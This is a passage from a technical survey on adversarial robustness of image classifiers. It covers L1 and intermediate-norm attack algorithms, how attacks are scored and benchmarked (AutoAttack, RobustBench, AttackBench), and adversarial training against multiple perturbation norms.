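PDGD and PDPGD look for the smallest perturbation without a fixed budget or a separate search for c. In each round, they change δ to reduce the weighted sum of its norm and a classification loss that penalizes the correct label. They then raise the weight on the loss if the label is still correct, and otherwise lower it so that reducing the norm matters more. ALMA adjusts its penalty in much the same way.

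PDGD, short for primal-dual gradient descent, takes ordinary gradient steps on the norm, which works for L2. The extra P in PDPGD stands for "proximal", the general term for steps like EAD's shrinkage. This step can set entries exactly to zero, so PDPGD suits L1. The amount it subtracts depends on the current weight, so it shrinks δ less while the attack is failing and more once the attack has succeeded. Other norms need a different proximal step, but the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

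### Projecting onto the budget and the box together

SLIDE and another L1 version of PGD projected δ onto the L1 budget and then clipped the image to the box. Croce and Hein showed that this order wastes part of the budget. The projection may assign a pixel a larger change than the box allows, and clipping then removes the excess without reassigning it to other pixels.

In the boxed four-pixel example, where the first pixel can fall by only 0.2, an L1 budget of 0.4 is just enough to lower the score from 1.2 to zero. Suppose each step adds −0.1 times the weights (4, −2, 1, 1) to δ. The first step gives (−0.4, 0.2, −0.1, −0.1), which has an L1 size of 0.8.

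Projecting this onto the budget subtracts 0.1 from each magnitude and gives (−0.3, 0.1, 0, 0). Clipping then reduces the first change to −0.2, so the attack uses only 0.3 of its budget of 0.4. The exact projection also subtracts an equal amount from each magnitude and limits each entry to its available room, but it subtracts only 0.067, which makes the total 0.4 after the limits apply.

| Round | Project, then clip | Score | Exact projection | Score |
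|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | (−0.2, 0.133, −0.033, −0.033) | 0.067 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 0.05, 0, 0) | 0.3 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.025, 0, 0) | 0.35 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | 0 |

The exact projection reaches the best solution in two rounds. With projection and clipping, the attack gets worse every round, because each step pushes the first pixel further past its limit and the projection compensates by reducing the second pixel's share of the budget. Croce and Hein prove that the exact projection always leaves the image at least as far from the original, in L1, as projection and clipping does. Both methods take essentially the same time to compute, proportional to n log n for n entries.

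Their attack, L1-APGD, combines this projection with steps that become sparser during the run:

- The first steps have L1 size ε and change a fifth of all entries, or 614 in a CIFAR-10 image.
- After every 4% of the iterations, the attack sets the number of entries per step to two-thirds of the number changed in the best perturbation so far.
- If that number has hardly fallen, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise it returns to a step size of ε and restarts from the best point.
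- The main version spends 30% of the iterations with a budget of 3ε, 30% with 2ε and the rest with ε, projecting onto the smaller budget each time.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent at an L1 budget of 12 for three of the twelve CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. Each attack ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran for 900.

| Norm used in training | EAD | SLIDE | L1-APGD |
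|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 61.3 |
| L2 | 37.7 | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| L∞ | 14.5 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

L1-APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on eleven of the twelve models, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. The exception was a model with masked gradients, where L1-APGD left 41.4% of images correctly classified and an L1 version of Square Attack left 20.2%.

These gains come from the whole attack. Croce and Hein isolate the effect of the projection only in curves plotted over a run. The projection helped in almost every case, but they describe the improvement to existing attacks, including SLIDE, as slight. Changing the sparsity during the run and starting with a larger budget probably account for much of the lead over SLIDE.

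Croce and Hein also built the L1 version of AutoAttack, which combines L1-APGD run with two losses, a minimum-norm attack called FAB, and the adapted Square Attack. One defence with a published L1 robust accuracy of 81.2% scored 15.1% against it, and another with a published 59.6% scored 7.6%, although they had to retrain the first from its developers' code.

### Capping the change to each entry

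An L1 attack can concentrate its budget on a few entries, but it may not need to. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, October 2026) tested this by keeping the L1 budget fixed and capping the change to each entry. The paper ran L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of FMN on six standard models, for 18 settings in all. The L1 budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 20 on ImageNet. The projection is the exact one above, except that an entry's room is now the smaller of the cap and the distance to the edge of the box.

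In each setting, they chose the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. The chosen caps ranged from 2/255 to 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, and the largest change to any entry fell by a median of 80%. The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which guarantees at least 95%. The tightness of the caps is more informative. With a budget of 4, an attack must change at least 64 entries to use its full budget under a cap of 16/255, and at least 510 under a cap of 2/255.

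The capped attacks might have used less of the budget. To check, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each image with a budget equal to the capped perturbation's L1 size. They measured the spread of each perturbation by its effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, which is exactly k for k changes of equal size. The table gives medians for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

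| Dataset and attack | Largest change, capped | Uncapped | Effective support, capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1-APGD | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90 | 37 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55 | 38 |
| ImageNet, L1-APGD | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,770 | 215 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.031 | 0.154 | 981 | 502 |

The uncapped reruns succeeded on at least 97% of the images on which the capped attacks had succeeded. For most of these images, a concentrated and a spread-out perturbation of the same L1 size both work.

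An attack has to apply the cap while it searches. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD and FMN both succeeded on about 92% of images when they used the joint projection. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to the cap, success fell to 46.7% for L1-APGD and 3.8% for FMN. Clipping probably hurts FMN more because FMN stops just past the decision boundary, so removing even a little of the change restores the correct label. L1-APGD keeps increasing the loss within its budget, which gives it some margin.

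Some attacks succeeded more often with a cap than without one. On an ImageNet vision transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations. On the ResNet-50, a similar gap shrank from 4 points to 2 when L1-APGD had five runs instead of one. SLIDE's results may also understate how much the cap reduces its success, because its uncapped runs used its original projection and its capped runs used the exact one.

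Results were less consistent for adversarially trained models. The median cap that kept 95% of success was 64/255, compared with 8/255 for standard models. L1-APGD still worked with a cap of 32/255 against a model trained for L1 robustness, but it had to be uncapped against two models trained for L∞ robustness. This makes sense because a tight cap puts every perturbation inside or close to the L∞ budget that such a model is trained to resist. SLIDE is an apparent exception on ImageNet, where it kept all its success at a cap of 4/255. It had little success to lose, because even without a cap it fooled the model on only 6% of images, compared with 21% for L1-APGD.

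### Norms between L1 and L2

An attacker can also spread an L1 perturbation more evenly by raising p slightly above 1 instead of adding a cap. In February 2026, Duhme and colleagues varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine network architectures and four datasets. For each p, they chose the budget that reduced a model's accuracy to a third of its normal value, so that all the attacks did similar damage.

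For every p above 1, they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe (AFW), an adaptive version of the Frank–Wolfe method. For the current gradient w, the best perturbation within the budget and the box changes entry i by

the smaller of roomᵢ and (|wᵢ| / (pμ))^(1/(p−1))

Here roomᵢ is how far the entry can move in the required direction, and μ is the common factor that makes the perturbation fit the budget. AFW then moves δ part of the way towards this perturbation.

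In the boxed four-pixel example, the smallest perturbation for p = 1.5 lies between those for L1 and L2.

| Norm | Smallest perturbation within the box |
|---|---|
| L1 | (−0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| L1.5 | (−0.2, 0.16, −0.04, −0.04) |
| L2 | (−0.2, 0.133, −0.067, −0.067) |

Duhme and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways that largely ignore tiny changes. They also used three measures of smoothness, based on how much the perturbation changes when it is blurred, when its fine detail is removed, or when each pixel is predicted from its neighbours. They rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p whose worst score was highest. The best values of p were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. Those for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were usually higher.

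The design of this method almost guarantees that it favours intermediate values. Smoothness rises with p and sparsity generally falls, so after rescaling, each end of the range scores close to zero on at least one property. The results don't show that L1 or L2 is a poor choice for an evaluator who cares about only one of these properties. They do suggest that a good compromise may lie near p = 1.4, since smoothness levelled off at about that value and sparsity fell steeply between 1.4 and 1.8.

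The result at p = 1 is harder to interpret because it comes from a different solver. AFW raises the size of each gradient entry to the power 1/(p − 1), which is undefined at p = 1, so Duhme and colleagues used L1-APGD there and ran AFW only down to p = 1.01. At p = 1.01 the power is 100, so an entry with half the gradient of another is changed about 10³⁰ times less. Lower values of p made the calculation unstable.

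The sparsity and smoothness of the perturbations both change noticeably between p = 1.01 and p = 1, although the L1.01 and L1 norms of a perturbation differ by at most about 8% for an image with 3,072 entries. The change must therefore come mainly from the solver.

The paper contradicts itself about which solver produces sparser perturbations. One passage describes L1-APGD's perturbations as noticeably less sparse than AFW's, while a later one describes them as more sparse by the same two measures. By the strict L0 count, L1-APGD's were less sparse on most models. Duhme and colleagues also say that the change of solver is the main reason sparsity peaks near p = 1.3 instead of at 1. That can't be the full explanation, because AFW produced all the results from p = 1.01 upwards, and if only the solver mattered, its perturbations should have been sparsest at 1.01.

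Using one solver throughout would have avoided the problem, and *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) had already given a Frank–Wolfe attack for L1. The attack ranks the entries by gradient and calculates how far each can move before it reaches the edge of the box.

### Norm or solver?

For a linear classifier, the norm and the box determine the shape of the smallest perturbation, apart from ties, so all solvers that find it return the same shape. In deep networks, the norm still has a strong effect. On ImageNet, for example, the peak change differs tenfold between EAD and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. But many perturbations of about the same L1 size can fool a standard network, and the solver determines which one an attack returns.

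Shirian and colleagues' uncapped runs show how much this choice can vary. On CIFAR-10, L1-APGD and SLIDE produced almost the same effective support, 37 and 38. On ImageNet, SLIDE's effective support was more than twice L1-APGD's, and its largest change was a third of L1-APGD's. Adding a cap to L1-APGD reduced its largest change by a factor of 29 at the same L1 size. No experiment so far varies the norm and the solver independently across the same models, so the evidence doesn't support a general estimate of how much each contributes.

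The norm seems to restrict a perturbation's shape more on adversarially trained models, where fewer perturbations work. On standard models, a sparse result from an L1 attack doesn't show that the model is vulnerable only to sparse changes. To claim this, an evaluator should rerun the attack with a cap on each entry and check whether the attack fails.

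## Scoring attacks, and how the score steers their improvement

Solvers for the same norm can return very different perturbations, so an evaluator needs a score to choose between them. How attacks rank often depends on the score used. Researchers also tune their attacks to the scores they expect to report, so a popular score affects which attacks improve.

### Two attacks, six scores

Suppose attacks A and B each try to fool a classifier on five images that it labels correctly without an attack. The table gives the L2 size of the smallest successful perturbation each attack finds for each image.

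| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | fails | fails |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A spends 100 queries per image and B spends 1,000, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model.

| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a budget of 0.25 | 40% | 0% | A |
| Success rate at a budget of 0.5 | 40% | 60% | B |
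| Mean distance over successes | 0.30 | 0.56 | A |
| Median distance, failures counted as infinite | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
| Area under the robustness curve, up to 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.56 | B |
| Area removed per 1,000 queries | 4.2 | 0.44 | A |

A success rate at one budget doesn't measure how an attack performs at other budgets. At a budget of 0.5, attack B's success rate would stay the same if its distance on the first image fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Developers who report only this score have no reason to look for a smaller perturbation once the perturbation is within the budget.

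The mean over successes favors A because A's mean leaves out the two hardest images. On the three images that both attacks solve, A's mean is 0.3 and B's is 0.4, a much smaller lead than in the table. B could even improve its mean, from 0.56 to 0.45, by failing on the fifth image. The median avoids this problem, but it wouldn't change if B needed a perturbation of 6 on the fourth image instead of 0.6.

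The area under the robustness curve uses every image. It equals the average distance, with failures and distances above the upper limit counted as the limit, so a stronger attack gives a smaller area. The score therefore depends on the chosen limit. Here, A's failure on the fifth image counts the same as B's success at exactly 1.0.

Without an attack, the area would be 1.0. Attack A removes 0.42 of it and attack B removes 0.44, so A does far better per query. But this ratio doesn't show whether A would improve with more queries. A fairer test gives both attacks the same query limit and records their distances at several query counts.

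### The MNIST challenge and its L∞ cap

Mądry and colleagues publicly challenged other researchers to attack their adversarially trained MNIST network. The rules allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3, which ruled out most perturbations from attacks designed for other norms. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped the cap and tried EAD, the elastic-net attack that favours a small L1 norm.

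They tested transfer by building adversarial examples on three undefended networks and checking whether the same images also fooled the defended one. The table gives their results for 1,000 digits with random target labels. The margin is how far the target's logit had to exceed every other logit on the undefended networks. The mean sizes include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
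|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 0.60 |
| Carlini and Wagner, margin 10 | 1.1% | 34.2 | 2.48 | 0.55 |
| Carlini and Wagner, margin 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| EAD, margin 10 | 27.4% | 25.8 | 3.21 | 0.88 |
| EAD, margin 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.18 | 1.00 |
| EAD, margin 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 1.00 |

With a margin of 50, EAD fooled the network far more often than PGD while making about half the total change. But EAD's perturbations were much larger in L∞, the only measure the challenge used. An attack like EAD would have broken the rules, so the challenge gave developers no reason to improve such attacks.

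The second row is a real example of a mean that makes an attack look better than it is. Carlini and Wagner's attack has the smallest mean L2 size in the table, but that mean covers only the 11 digits on which it succeeded. At the same margin, EAD succeeded on 274 digits.

The network's developers trained it to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and EAD moved at least one pixel across almost the whole range, so these results do not contradict the robustness claimed for the network. Testing against large, sparse changes requires a second norm. Raising the 0.3 cap would not have solved the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with an L∞ budget of 0.4 or more, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits, roughly what it would get by always guessing the same digit.

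### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack became the standard test because it needs no tuning. Croce and Hein fixed four attacks in advance:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 iterations.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, run for 100 iterations against each of the nine most likely wrong labels.
- The minimum-norm attack FAB, run against the same nine labels.
- Square Attack, the random search without gradients, run for 5,000 queries.

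AutoAttack runs each of its attacks only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. In 2020, Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 points. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those.

Using several attacks matters because each can fail badly on its own. On one defence, FAB left accuracy unchanged at 79.28%, while Square Attack lowered it to 20.44% and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%. Across all 49 models, targeted APGD was at most 12 points worse than the best single attack, but FAB was up to 59 points worse, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89.

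*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) bases its leaderboard on AutoAttack and includes more than 120 evaluations. It uses the usual CIFAR-10 budgets for L∞ and L2 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and only an L∞ budget on ImageNet. If another attack finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard lists that figure too. A separate leaderboard covers ordinary image corruptions.

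The leaderboard doesn't accept models that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop before answering. Such features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. Croce and colleagues preferred to test fewer models reliably than to include more and overestimate the robustness of some.

The leaderboard's maintainers left out L0 and L1 because L∞ and L2 were the most studied norms. This choice tends to keep them the most studied. A developer who wants a high rank has to build a model that resists L∞ or L2 perturbations at one fixed size, and gains nothing from making it resist sparse ones. Attack developers also get a large set of models and published scores to beat in those two norms. The maintainers recognised a similar risk in earlier practice, when researchers tested most new L∞ attacks on the same two defences per dataset.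 They warned that some attacks might already be overfitted to those defences.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the budget of 8/255 used on CIFAR-10. It reports that simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's images at this budget almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. Detection appeared to become even easier at higher resolutions. Detectability matters for a deployed system that screens its inputs, but less for a researcher who wants to know whether a classifier errs anywhere within the budget, because an attack that maximises the loss is not designed to avoid detection or to use less than the full budget.

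### The optimality index

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks over the whole robustness curve. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any tested attack found. Together, these distances define the curve of an imaginary best attack. The score compares how much area each attack removes with how much the best attack removes:

optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − area for the best attack)

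Here ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack fools the model on every image. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area under the accuracy curve for an attack that never succeeds. An attack therefore scores 0 if it finds no adversarial example within ε₀ and 1 if it matches the best distance on every image.

In the five-image example, the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so ε₀ is 1.0 and the best attack leaves an area of 0.48. Attack A scores 0.42/0.52, or 81%, and B scores 0.44/0.52, or 85%.

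These scores depend on which other attacks are in the pool. If someone adds an attack C that improves only the fifth image, with a distance of 0.8, then ε₀ drops to 0.8, A's score rises to 83% and B's falls to 78%. A now ranks above B, although neither attack's results changed, because C removed the part of the curve where B had an advantage.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image. AttackBench counts the queries itself and keeps the best perturbation found during the run, because many attack programs return only the last one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, it searches for the smallest budget that succeeds on each image. The table gives the best average optimality in each norm on CIFAR-10.

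| Norm | Leading attack | Optimality | Fifth-placed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | 39.3% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | about 70% |
| L2 | DDN, level with APGD | 92.9% | 90.8% |
| L∞ | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | 90.8% |

The choice of attack matters most in L0 and least in L2, where the top five attacks are nearly equal. Most of the leading attacks rescale the gradient so that its magnitude doesn't determine the step size, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

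The query limit also affects the ranking. The benchmark limited Carlini and Wagner's long search for c to 2,000 queries, and the L∞ version of their attack scored 62.5%. That score is useful to someone who can make only 2,000 queries, but it doesn't show how the attack performs with the full search.

Scores can differ more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. In L1, the original APGD code scored about 91% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART starts the attack from five random points by default, which uses up the queries before the search can reach small budgets. On ImageNet in L2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and the version in AdvLib scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss. This may not fully explain the gap, because the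 two implementations gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

The unlimited-budget check that evaluators use to detect masked gradients can also reveal faulty attack runs. The Foolbox version of Brendel and Bethge's L2 attack succeeded on only 38% of inputs, which suggests a problem with the code or its settings rather than a robust model.

### Building ensembles for the whole curve

No single attack reached 100% optimality, so combining several should give a better estimate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated the choice of attacks, using AutoAttack's components, but only for a single perturbation budget. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles for the full curve across budgets in L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

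They ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks on 30 defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. They chose the ensembles on 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. The selection is greedy:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every way to add an attack or give a chosen one more queries, up to 1,000 for any single run.
3. Divide each option's gain in average optimality by the number of queries it adds.
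4. Apply the option with the highest ratio, and repeat until the total reaches the limit or nothing helps.

The procedure can add a restart from a random point only after the ordinary run is in the ensemble. It selects attacks only for what they add to the ensemble, so it left DDN out of the L2 ensemble even though DDN led AttackBench's L2 ranking.

The table gives mean optimality on the 13 test models, calculated from the published scores for each model. The last two columns count the models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack.

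| Norm | Largest share of queries | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | – | 97.1% | 99.3% | – | – |
| L1 | APGDmin | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | PDGD | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | APGDmin | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

The gain over AutoAttack is largest in L2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat it on 12 models. AutoAttack stops once it causes a misclassification, so the average number of queries it used per image ranged from 372 to 7,006 across the L2 test models.

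In L∞, each method usually wins by the score its developers designed it for, the ensemble over the whole curve and AutoAttack at the usual budget. The curve comparison may slightly understate AutoAttack's strength, because Scionis and colleagues joined its ten results with straight lines, which lie above a curve that flattens as it falls. The L2 result still holds, because the ensemble also did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models at the usual budget, which required no interpolation.

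Raising the limit from 4,000 to 12,000 queries added 2.1 points of optimality in L0, 1.1 in L1, 0.7 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. This order fits the idea that researchers put more effort into attacks for norms with a standard score, since L∞ is the most studied norm and RobustBench covers L2 and L∞, where the gains were smallest. But L∞ may also be easier to search, and these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

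These scores are relative to a pool of only white-box gradient attacks, so an ensemble can score well on a model with masked gradients even if every attack in the pool fails. Evaluators who use the new ensembles should add a gradient-free attack, as AutoAttack does with Square Attack.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Scionis and colleagues also used AutoAttack to rank the defences at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking across these budgets. Under L∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences shifted by at least two places.

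Large moves in rank don't always reflect large differences in robustness. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 defences had robust accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so the lowest of them could overtake the other five by gaining just over three points, or about 30 images in a test set of 1,000.

Some reversals are larger. At the usual L2 budget, a CIFAR-10 model trained against L∞ perturbations scored 71.1% and one trained against three norms scored 58.9%, but the second model did better at larger budgets. In L∞, the paper found only one pair of models that changed order above the usual budget, so the other rank changes must happen at smaller budgets, where accuracy on unaltered images matters more.

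An evaluator can also use the curves to reject a weak model early, because more queries can only lower a measured robustness curve. If a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established model's curve after 12,000, continuing the attack on the new model to 12,000 queries can't reverse the result. A different attack could still reverse it if it worked much better on the established model.

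### Which parts of an attack help

Scoring a whole attack doesn't show which part made it strong, so Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into six parts and recombined them. They used four losses, three ways of ranking pixels, three step types (L0, L2 and L∞), four optimisers, random starts on or off, and Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable on or off. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, which they tested on seven datasets covering images, malware, phishing sites and network traffic.

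The researchers first ranked the attacks by the budget needed to push an MNIST classifier's accuracy below 1%. DeepFool and FAB never got it that low, so they counted as complete failures. Yet accuracy fell almost vertically under both, making them two of the best L2 attacks at small budgets. The researchers therefore switched to a score based on the area between an attack's accuracy curve and the lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each budget. Some versions of the score also penalize computing time.

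The value of each part depended on the norm:

- **L0:** Random starts did badly.
- **L2:** Most attacks performed similarly. L∞ steps, which change every pixel equally, beat L2 steps in 21 of 42 comparisons even though the score measured L2 size.
- **L∞:** The tanh variable clearly hurt. Across all norms, all 86 statistically significant comparisons went against it.

Random starts won 51 of 83 significant comparisons overall, but advice to use them based on that total would be wrong for L0. The choice of score can also reverse a result. DeepFool's rule for choosing pixels beat JSMA's in L0 on MNIST under the 1% score, but the paper recommends JSMA's rule based on the area score. It does not explain the reversal.

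Attack rankings carried over poorly from one norm to another, especially between L0 and L∞, and from ordinary models to adversarially trained ones. On MNIST, the ten attacks that ranked highest under L2 against an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. A developer who tunes an attack on undefended models may therefore be improving parts that don't help against defended ones.

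The choice of loss shows the same problem. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained models, but in only about 51% on ordinary ones. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well because the models were also trained with it. The 96% figure seems to conflict with Croce and Hein's results, in which DLR gave lower average robust accuracy, but their average includes defences with masked gradients. Croce and Hein's figures for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also favour cross-entropy. APGD left 44.75% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 46.03% with untargeted DLR, even though the DLR version had five random starts.

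### Checklist for reading an attack result

- Check the norm, the budget and the pixel scale. For L0, check whether the count is of pixels or channel values.
- Find out how the score treats failures. If a mean leaves them out, compare the attacks only on images where both succeeded.
- Count all the queries, including restarts, target labels and searches for settings.
- Look for the name of the program and the loss, because two versions of one attack can differ by 60 points.
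- See whether the attack succeeds on every image when its budget is unlimited.
- Look for results at smaller and larger budgets, and on models that the developers did not use for tuning.
- For an optimality score, check which attacks were in the pool and whether any of them works without gradients.

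## Training and certifying a model against more than one norm

Developers make models more robust by attacking the training images and training on the results. The model then mainly resists perturbations within the norm and budget used for training, and it may be far weaker against perturbations bounded in other norms.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low total loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even at the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

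minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }

Each round of training does the following:

1. Attack a batch of images using the current weights, usually with a few steps of PGD.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images.
3. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, treating the perturbations as fixed.

Step 3 holds the worst perturbation fixed, although it changes with the weights. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, justify this with Danskin's theorem, which lets us compute the gradient of a maximum at the point that attains it. PGD doesn't find the exact maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the method works well in practice.

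The objective includes only perturbations inside the ball, so training doesn't directly penalise errors outside it. For a linear classifier, training favours weights with a small dual norm, which limit how much an attacker can lower the score. The table compares two classifiers by how much each unit of perturbation budget lowers the score, ignoring the box constraint.

| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
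|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If both classifiers are equally accurate without an attack, L∞ training favors the one that relies on a single pixel, L1 training favors the one that spreads its weight over all four pixels, and L2 training favors neither.

### Models tested outside their training norm

Scionis and colleagues attacked every model in their pool under every norm, regardless of which norm it was trained on. The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of six CIFAR-10 models under the 12,000-query ensembles at the usual budgets.

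| Model | Norm used in training | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L∞ | 7.8 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| C8 | L1 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 35.7 |
| C11 | L2 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 44.0 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| C16 | L0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| C10 | L∞ | 4.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |

The models differ in architecture and training data, so the training norm doesn't explain every difference in accuracy. C10 and C11 are the closest pair because they share a ResNet-18 design and a training method. In this pair, training on L2 instead of L∞ lowered L∞ accuracy by 13 points but raised L2 accuracy by 12 points and L1 accuracy by 39.

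Croce and Hein (2021) made a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* by training the same ResNet-18 design separately on L∞, L2 and L1. The L∞-trained network scored 48.1% in L∞ and 6.3% in L1, while the L1-trained network scored 22.1% in L∞ and 59.5% in L1. All three networks scored between 59.7% and 68.7% in L2. L∞ training therefore gives much more L2 robustness than the norm inequalities guarantee, but almost no L1 robustness.

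Robustness to L1 carries over to L0 better than the reverse. On larger networks, Croce and Hein measured 40.9% accuracy under an L0 attack after L1 training, compared with 13.2% after L2 training and 7.3% after L∞ training. But C16, which was trained on changes to 120 pixels, has almost no robustness in L1. Its training probably made it robust to changes in a limited number of pixels, while an L1 attacker can also make faint changes to many more.

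Scionis and colleagues also score each defence on its whole robustness curve. They construct an imaginary best defence by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved. A model's score is the area under its curve as a percentage of the area under the imaginary defence's curve. C16 ranks first of 20 in L0 with 72.2%, but 18th in L∞ with 13.5%. C6 ranks first in L∞ with 87.7% and 13th in L0 with 36.0%.

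Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested whether robustness to one type of perturbation carries over to others, using full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, an L∞ attack on the image's JPEG coefficients, and elastic deformation, which moves pixels smoothly to nearby positions. They tested every network against 32 combinations of attack type and budget.

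Compared with L∞ training, L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the others. Training against large elastic deformations improved resistance to them but generally lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. Lp robustness is therefore weak evidence of robustness to changes that move pixels, and training for those changes can reduce Lp robustness.

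Kang and colleagues warn that poorly chosen budgets can create or hide such effects, so they recommend a range of budgets for each attack. Training at the smallest budget should barely reduce ordinary accuracy, and the largest should either reduce accuracy substantially or confuse people. Their conclusion about L2 and L∞ training held across the whole range of L∞ budgets where L∞ training helped, so it does not depend on matching two particular values of ε.

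### Why L∞ and L1 robustness can conflict

The weaknesses in other norms might simply mean that developers need to train on all the norms. But *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, the paper that introduced SLIDE, proves that for some data no classifier can resist both L∞ and L1 attacks. The proof uses a simple distribution. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

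- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. For inputs with label +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can lower the sum by only 2, but an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 can lower every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of the sum to −300. The strong feature is instead vulnerable to the L1 attack, which can use its whole budget to change +1 to −1. The L∞ attack can change the strong feature by only 0.06, which is too little to reverse its sign.

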